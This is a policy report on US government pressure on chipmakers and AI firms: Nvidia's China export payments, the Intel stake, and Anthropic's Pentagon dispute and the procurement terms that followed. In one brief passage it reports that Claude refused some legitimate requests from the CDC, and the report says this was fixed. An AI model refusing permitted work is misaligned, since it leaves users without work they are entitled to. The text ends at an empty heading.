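That month Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a larger cut, 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote most of the conditions into a rule that also covers AMD's MI325X. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's main terms. Exporters may not send China more than half the quantity they ship to American customers, they must screen their buyers, and an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the US on their way to China.

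Nvidia needed China's approval as well as America's. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the three months to October 25. A 25% charge on that amount would be $600 million, though the tariff depends on the chips' value at customs. The sales Huang had won through months of lobbying were equal to about 2.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the previous quarter, which was $96.2 billion.

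The terms changed again on November 16, when the administration tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and moved to limit sales to foreign data centres that would give Chinese companies remote access. A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why. It had also asked for permission to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips there, and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

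### Legal doubts and who could raise them

The Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applies the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because Congress had set it as a percentage of the cargo's value. The government may charge exporters for services, but the charge must roughly match what they use. If the 15% is a tax on exports, it clearly fails that test.

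The government has two decent replies. The first is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and a court might not regard a payment made under a bargain as a tax. The second, stronger reply is that an H20 shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China is not exported from any state. The H200s do pass through the US, but the government collects a tariff when they arrive, and the Constitution allows import tariffs. A challenger would have to persuade a judge to treat that tariff as a disguised export tax, on the grounds that these chips enter the country only to be re-exported.

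The 15% payment may also conflict with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Officials could argue that the payment is a condition of the licence, not a fee for handling the application. But an agency could then charge any amount for a licence as long as it processed the application for free, and the ban would have little practical effect.

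A challenge in federal court needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning one with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company that paid would have the clearest injury, but by suing it would risk losing the licences it had paid for. Ordinary taxpayers and individual members of Congress usually lack standing.

Shareholders have also turned to derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, normally after showing that it would be futile to ask the directors to do so. Paisner has brought one against Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department, and a separate case against Nvidia's directors over the 15% and 25% payments. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that two Nvidia stockholders had already sued in January 2026 for the company's records of the agreements. Nvidia's lawyers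 answer that the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations. That answer fits the 25% tariff much better than the 15% payment, because by Nvidia's own account the government had published no regulation for the 15%.

The legal dispute over the Intel deal is about whether any law allowed the government to take the shares. Paisner says that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a public company, as it did for banks in the 2008 financial crisis, and that the CHIPS Act provides only for grants and loan guarantees. The Commerce Department relies on wording in the Act that lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary." Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised or void.

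Paisner also objects that Intel's law firm for the deal was Skadden, which had reached its own settlement with Trump five months earlier. The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware state court to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the judge to dismiss the case.

### A return for taxpayers, or a price for fair treatment

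The administration's case is strongest for Intel. Lutnick argued that the government was delivering money the Biden administration had already committed and getting equity for it. If public money rescues a company, taxpayers can reasonably expect to share in the recovery. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on December 1, 2026, the full stake was worth $27.1 billion. That was about three times the grants that funded it, but down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. Some critics thought the government had asked for too little. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that Trump had attached no conditions to protect workers or taxpayers.

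The administration also makes an industrial argument in Nvidia's case. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Chinese firms that build their AI on Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, and the US can still withhold its best products. On this view, a company that profits from an exception to a security rule should share the profit with the public.

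Critics reply that a payment can't make a dangerous export safer. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, paying the Treasury 15% wouldn't change that, and if it wouldn't help, there was no security reason to block it. The conditions in the January 2026 rule partly address this objection, because the testing, screening and quantity limits have a plausible security purpose, though the 25% does not.

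The other main objection is to how officials got what they wanted. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute called the pressure on Intel "straight-up coercion," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. He worries that companies will choose what pleases the government over what is best for the business, and a rise in the share price does not resolve that concern. The objection is stronger for Intel, which had a signed grant agreement and gave up stock to get the money released, than for Nvidia, which wanted permission for sales it had no right to make. But both companies learned that their terms depended heavily on the president's opinion of their chief executive.

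### Huang's resignation and return

Huang worked hard to keep that opinion favourable. He travelled to China with Trump in May 2026, and in August he took a call from the president on speakerphone while on stage, as Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026) describes. In September, Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety commitment.

Nvidia's access may have helped it in other ways. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips, and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have caused the transfer, but doesn't prove it.

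On November 12, 2026, Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China. He denied compromising national security or company secrets. Trump publicly called for his return, Vice President JD Vance urged the board to reinstate him, and officials assured the company that they had no security concerns. The board rejected Huang's offer to come back, but days later, on November 23, it reinstated him as president and chief executive. News reports from the period in between, including a Reuters story of November 19, call him Nvidia's former chief executive.

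Trump said "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% that day, so the directors may have had good commercial reasons too. Even so, the president now had influence over Nvidia's choice of chief executive as well as its export licences. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised to investigate any wrongdoing by the administration, Huang or other Nvidia executives, and his party was poised to take control of both houses of Congress.

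## Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

Dario Amodei had far less goodwill in Washington than Jensen Huang when Anthropic began negotiating with the Pentagon in the autumn of 2025. The two sides disagreed about one contract term, which Amodei and a senior Pentagon official discussed fairly politely by email for three months. The dispute ended with the president calling Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth excluding the company from defence work.

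### A year of friction

Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, calling Trump a "feudal warlord," and he opposed Trump's January 2025 decision to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Their main policy dispute was over state regulation of AI. That spring a Republican budget bill included a measure to block such regulation. Anthropic lobbied against it in private, and in June Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Senate removed the measure in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

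Anthropic had also hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the hires as a sign that the company would not support the president's agenda. He also noticed that Amodei had gone to the World Economic Forum instead of the inauguration. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that suited it. Futurism reported that he had also called Amodei "woke."

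Amodei replied that month with a blog post rejecting "inaccurate claims" about the company and pointing to views that he and Vice President Vance both held. The post didn't calm the dispute. In December he went to Washington to meet administration officials and several senators, hoping to repair relations.

It is hard to tell how much this history influenced the Pentagon, which gave Anthropic new work while it was unfolding. But by February 2026 an unnamed official was complaining that Anthropic was the most "ideological" of the AI companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The same official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

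### What the Pentagon had bought

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the versions made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts.

By then, a Pentagon counterintelligence agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. In June 2025 Claude received the highest security authorisation for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

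Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic's agreement was for finding uses for Claude and eventually designing a prototype, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what the company had earned. Its position on classified networks mattered more, because in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work.

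Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy, a contractual list of things they may not do with its models. Anthropic had already relaxed this policy for the Pentagon's partners, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It had also made Claude Gov less likely than the commercial model to refuse such requests. But it had always prohibited everyone from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

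Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It supplies a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, which tests it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the government then tests. If an analyst broke the surveillance limit, Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it, and could then do little except complain that the customer had broken the contract.

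A developer's training of a model before delivery can still influence which requests the model refuses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result or thought the refusals were deliberate. The Pentagon later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

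### Anthropic's case for two limits

The negotiation began with GenAI.mil, an AI platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it could join only if it accepted an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use an AI model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. Later in 2025, the Pentagon extended the demand to every use of Claude, including under existing contracts. Hegseth made the clause standard for the Pentagon's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the same two.

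Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons that fire on their own. It had never trained or tested the model for that use. A language model draws each answer from a range of probable ones, so it can respond differently to the same request, and it sometimes presents false information as fact. Someone in an office can catch such a mistake, but in an autonomous weapon it may kill a civilian or an American soldier before anyone notices it.

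Anthropic did not oppose fully autonomous weapons on principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make AI reliable enough for them, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Because the limit was based on reliability, it could end once the technology improved.

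The surveillance limit was different, because a more capable model would make the problem worse. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Any one record may reveal little. Combining thousands into a picture of someone's life used to take so much work that agencies could do it for only a few people, but an AI system could do it for millions. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Some agencies have interpreted the ruling as not covering data they buy.

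Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic on this point. ACLU and CDT (2026) argued in a court brief that existing law does not adequately protect people in the US from AI surveillance, and that such surveillance could discourage them from speaking freely and make discriminatory profiling easier. Anthropic's main objection was moral. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

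### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon replied that these decisions belonged to the government. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Congress makes the law and that no company should add "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic or what its usage policy will forbid next year.

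Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted guardrails and would follow the laws on surveillance, but that suppliers would not decide how it operated. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, in place since 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

He also argued, on practical grounds, that some defences have to react faster than a person can. The Republic reported that he asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* traces the argument over autonomy to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and describes the military's plans to give swarms of armed drones more independence. Anthropic could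 write an exception for each of these, but nobody can anticipate every weapon or emergency in a contract, and a supplier and a general may disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass." One Pentagon official summed up the objection as "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," according to Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026).

The Pentagon's argument is strong on who should decide but much weaker on whether the limits had done any harm. Anthropic said that to its knowledge they had not affected a single mission, and the Pentagon had accepted them for about two years while praising Claude. The official who spoke to Albergotti said the dispute had nothing to do with using Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. If so, accepting the limits would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon at the time, and it was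 mainly defending a principle.

Anthropic's position also had a weakness. If the law permits too much surveillance, a clause in one supplier's contract gives poor protection, because the Pentagon can buy a different model. Albergotti quotes a Lawfare argument that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defence secretary bargaining with a start-up. Amodei claimed only that Anthropic should not have to supply the tool, not that it could stop the government. He told Michael more than once that the company would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

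### Missiles, emails and the Venezuela raid

Michael, a former Uber executive, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began examining Anthropic's contracts, some from the Biden administration. His financial disclosures show that he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). This is a reason for some caution about his account, though it doesn't show that the stock influenced him.

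The two men clashed early, at a meeting in December. Michael asked what would happen if Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons prevented Claude from helping to stop missiles heading for the US. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael was outraged, and he later said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected a call in real time before any exception. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also describes the two sides' accounts as starkly different.

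Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei could have meant an offer of exceptions to show flexibility, and Michael could have heard it as a private company claiming a say in a war. If Anthropic's written drafts were as the company describes them, they are better evidence of what it was asking for than anyone's memory of the conversation. Even so, Michael later said Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain."

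In January 2026, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote to ask whether Amodei was ready to change his position. Amodei replied on January 15 and explained the two limits in detail. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. In the emails, Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles." He also wrote that the Pentagon did not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, so an exemption for missile defence would not resolve his objection.

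That same month the US military used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Afterwards an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role. Nobody has published what the employee said, but a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

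The exchange probably did more damage than any of the emails, because it gave the Pentagon a real operation to worry about. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes how defence leaders then realised how much they depended on Claude and that they could lose access to it. Having only one model on classified networks was a weakness, whatever the employee had meant, but the Pentagon could fix it by approving a second one.

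Meanwhile both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the misuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Pentagon officials told reporters that they might cut Anthropic off, and one promised to "make sure they pay a price." Michael and Amodei complained about the news coverage in their emails. On the night of February 15 Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*).

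### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, bringing his deputy, the Pentagon's top lawyer, his chief spokesman and two under secretaries, including Michael. According to the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

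He then gave Anthropic until late Friday afternoon, February 27, to accept the all-lawful-uses clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. A Pentagon official told Albergotti he would do both.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. According to a senior official cited in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the government planned to use the law to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the military's needs without any safeguards. A defence consultant suggested that Anthropic could fight this in court by arguing that Claude Gov was custom software, not the kind of commercial product the law covers. The Commerce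 Department's rules for orders under the law also generally let a company turn down a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

The government could have argued that it might not need Anthropic to build anything new, because Claude was already on its networks and only a contract restricted its use. A demand to retrain the model would have been much harder to justify. Albergotti expected Hegseth to use the Act and thought this might suit both sides, since Amodei could comply without having agreed. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

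The Pentagon then made what it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). On February 26 its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called its request "simple" and "common-sense" (Salcedo 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines," and published his refusal the same day. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request." Michael responded by calling him a "liar" with a "God complex."

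### The posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. Washington time, before the deadline, Trump posted that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies that needed to phase it out, like the Pentagon, would have up to six months. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. He said that if the company didn't help with the transition, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" and it would face civil and criminal consequences.

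Hegseth posted at 5:14 p.m., 13 minutes after the deadline that officials had given reporters. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting a veto over military operations, and ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. In the same post, he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and he called the decision final.

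Anthropic said that evening that no amount of intimidation would change its position and that it would challenge any designation in court. It had not heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks. Within hours the US launched air strikes on Iran. The military used Claude in the strikes, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic cites. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day as the posts.

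### The letters and the leaked memo

Michael and Amodei continued to negotiate while Michael's colleagues prepared the formal exclusion.

| Date (2026) | The government's action | The negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2–3 | Michael writes a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat"; Hegseth signs the designation the next day | Amodei and Michael are still exchanging drafts |
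| March 4 | Hegseth's letters, dated March 3, reach Anthropic at 8:48 p.m. | That morning, Michael emails Amodei: "I think we are very close here" |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove Claude; Michael posts that there is no active negotiation | Amodei says that the recent talks have been productive |

Hegseth sent two letters because he was using two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. The first letter gave no reason beyond the wording of the statute. Michael gave the reasons in a memo, which Anthropic did not see until after it had sued. He wrote that Anthropic's insistence on its terms had increased the risk and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He finished the memo three days after Hegseth announced his conclusion.

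Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) described the talks as resumed on March 5. Michael denied this the same day in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). His denial may have been literally true by then, but it gave the public a very different impression from his email the day before.

On March 4 the technology news site The Information published a memo Amodei had written to his staff within hours of the February 27 posts. He called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them "straight up lies." In quotations reprinted by techyes, he said the administration was hostile partly because "we haven't donated to Trump" and because Anthropic had not given him "dictator-style praise."

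In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised on March 5 for the tone of the memo. He said he had written it on a difficult day, that it was out of date, and that it did not reflect his considered views. He denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He promised to supply Claude to the military at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

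### Essential and dangerous at once

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory," because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. Strictly speaking, a supplier can be both. A buyer may depend heavily on a company it doesn't trust, and greater dependence makes the lack of trust matter more. This is the Pentagon's best answer, and it fits Michael's alarm after the Venezuela raid. An official told Axios before the February meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now."

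That answer would justify quickly bringing in a second supplier, with a transition period, but not using the Defense Production Act. If officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, forcing the company to keep supplying the Pentagon would have been reckless. The six-month phase-out is also hard to reconcile with Michael's memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, yet the military kept using it in a war. Two days after writing the memo, he also told Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

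Some officials apparently shared these doubts. In a Defense One article quoted by Anthropic, one official who evaluates supply chain threats said there was no evidence of such a risk and called the decision "ideologically driven." The official was anonymous and the remark served Anthropic's interests, but it is consistent with what Hegseth said and did not say on February 24.

### Amodei's choices

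Amodei gave the Pentagon several ways to avoid a confrontation. He dropped most of Anthropic's restrictions, offered to allow missile defence and promised an orderly handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. His emails were respectful, and Hornstein observed in The Information that Amodei had kept his temper in public before the memo leaked. None of this satisfied Michael, who wanted Anthropic to give up the principle that it could set any limits.

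Amodei's public campaign made a settlement harder. He had written about AI and surveillance for years and had good reason to continue, but the essay and the interview came while he was asking the Pentagon for concessions on the same subjects. Michael thought Anthropic was using the negotiation for publicity. Publishing the refusal a day before the deadline also meant that Hegseth would have to back down publicly or carry out his threat. However, Hegseth had set the ultimatum, and officials had described it to reporters the same day, so a private refusal might not have stayed private. Those public statements later helped Anthropic prove retaliation in the California lawsuit.

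The leaked memo was a clearer mistake. Amodei sent it to employees while reporters were writing about the company every day, and in it he mocked the officials he was negotiating with and the president they worked for. The leak can't have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before The Information published the memo. It may have helped end the talks. Michael went from "very close" to "no active" negotiation in about a day, and the leak came in between, but so did the delivery of Hegseth's letters.

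Amodei's most important decision may have been about one phrase on surveillance. According to his memo, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data." Amodei told his staff that the phrase exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most, and that he found the request "very suspicious." The memo is his own account, he later regretted its tone, and his February 26 email suggests that the two sides were further apart. If the account is accurate, Anthropic could have kept its wording on autonomous weapons and a general promise about surveillance, but it would have given up protection against the analysis of data the government buys, the practice Amodei had described in public.

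Many people at Anthropic and among Amodei's advisers believed the two sides had been very close to a deal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In late March, they were urging him and the Pentagon to quietly reopen the talks.

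## The terms other AI suppliers accepted

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over a demand that officials were making of every AI supplier, that contracts allow all lawful uses of the supplier's AI. One sentence in a January 2026 memo made this clause Pentagon policy. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted it in one form or another. By March officials had also drafted a version for civilian agencies. Industry strongly opposed that version, and its drafters had removed it by June.

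### From "woke AI" to any lawful use

The administration's first conditions on AI suppliers concerned models' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it stops agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and allows only those that follow "Unbiased AI Principles." These require a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they forbid its developer from deliberately building partisan opinions into it. In December the Office of Management and Budget, which sets government-wide purchasing policy, told agencies to revise their buying rules and required suppliers to disclose more about their models.

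A company could comply with all of this and still forbid its customers to use a model for surveillance. Hegseth addressed this in an AI strategy memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) sent to senior leaders on January 9. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," he banned models with ideological "tuning" and told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity and 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

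Emil Michael later connected the two subjects more directly. In an interview quoted in Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*, he said that if Claude had a "policy bias," he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons, because he could not trust its answers. The worry has some basis, since Anthropic both writes the usage policy and trains the model. But a supplier can forbid one use in its contract and still sell a model that gives sound answers about everything else, so Michael would need test results to show that Claude's answers on permitted uses were unsound.

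A standard clause also has practical advantages. Hegseth wanted to give several companies' models to three million military and civilian staff. If each company had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer who switched models would have to learn new rules, and a supplier could rewrite its list during a war.

Other parts of the memo put speed ahead of caution. Hegseth wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may do something its developers or users did not intend. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. These include the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, which are a policy and which OpenAI's agreement partly depends on.

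*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders a memo that October on carrying out the "woke AI" order's demands for truth-seeking and neutrality.

### What civilian agencies asked for

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys software and other goods for much of the civilian government. On March 6, two days after Hegseth's letters reached Anthropic, it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The licence would have overridden the suppliers' own terms of sale.

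The draft went further than Hegseth's memo by forbidding an AI system to refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies." Suppliers would probably have had to switch off any filters they had added to enforce their own rules. But they would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they could have left in place the refusals they had trained into it.

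Companies objected to the licence, a ban on foreign components and the breadth of the clause. GSA published a new version on June 17 without the licence or the rule against refusals. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the government could now use a system only for the purposes of the particular contract, and only with the features that the supplier sold commercially. But the neutrality requirement became stricter. In March suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, and in June they had to ensure that their systems followed them.

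GSA relaxed that requirement too in the version it issued on September 28. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), suppliers now need only make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that gives accurate and objective answers. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the clause took effect on October 19 and that contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. The clause still overrides a supplier's terms where the two conflict, but the summary of the changes in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* does not mention a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence.

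Officials kept some ways to put pressure on a supplier. They can suspend a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content." In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that an administration could use this phrase to call some view ideological and then refuse to work with the company. If an agency ends a contract for cause, it can also charge the supplier up to 25% of the order's value for the cost of removing the model.

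The clause also requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days if a change to a model materially weakens its safety guardrails. This gives some support to the administration's claim that it does not oppose safety measures.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, including one from Palantir asking it to withdraw the rule. Suppliers could object alongside dozens of others through an ordinary public process, and no company had to refuse a cabinet secretary by itself. That probably helps explain why they got much of what they wanted from GSA while Anthropic got nothing from the Pentagon. It probably also helped that GSA, unlike the Pentagon, was not trying to replace its only supplier during a war.

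### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to supply AI for classified military networks late on February 27, hours after Trump and Hegseth had banned Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that he said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force." Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the following days, and that Claude became the most downloaded app in the country for a while.

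OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the contract and a long defence of it. It lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's. But OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon may use its system "for all lawful purposes," a term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI relies on existing law, limits on where the model runs, and its own filters and staff to protect its red lines.

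The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This adds little to those rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets up reviews for such weapons instead of banning them. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander exercises the human judgement the directive requires by deciding to launch a weapon, and that no rule requires a person to control each shot. Altman's phrase "human responsibility" has the same weakness, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target.

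The original wording on surveillance was also weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, but did not mention data that agencies buy, which was Amodei's main worry.

On March 2 OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking with personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the changes after the public backlash but had not formally signed them.

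The amendment is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position towards Anthropic. Amodei said his talks had stalled over a phrase about analysing bulk data. Within days, the Pentagon gave OpenAI explicit wording on much the same subject. One explanation is that OpenAI had already conceded the principle. Its ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws," so Michael could present it as a restatement of the law rather than a company's own rule. The Pentagon also badly needed a second supplier for its classified networks, and OpenAI was losing customers over the deal.

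### If the law changes

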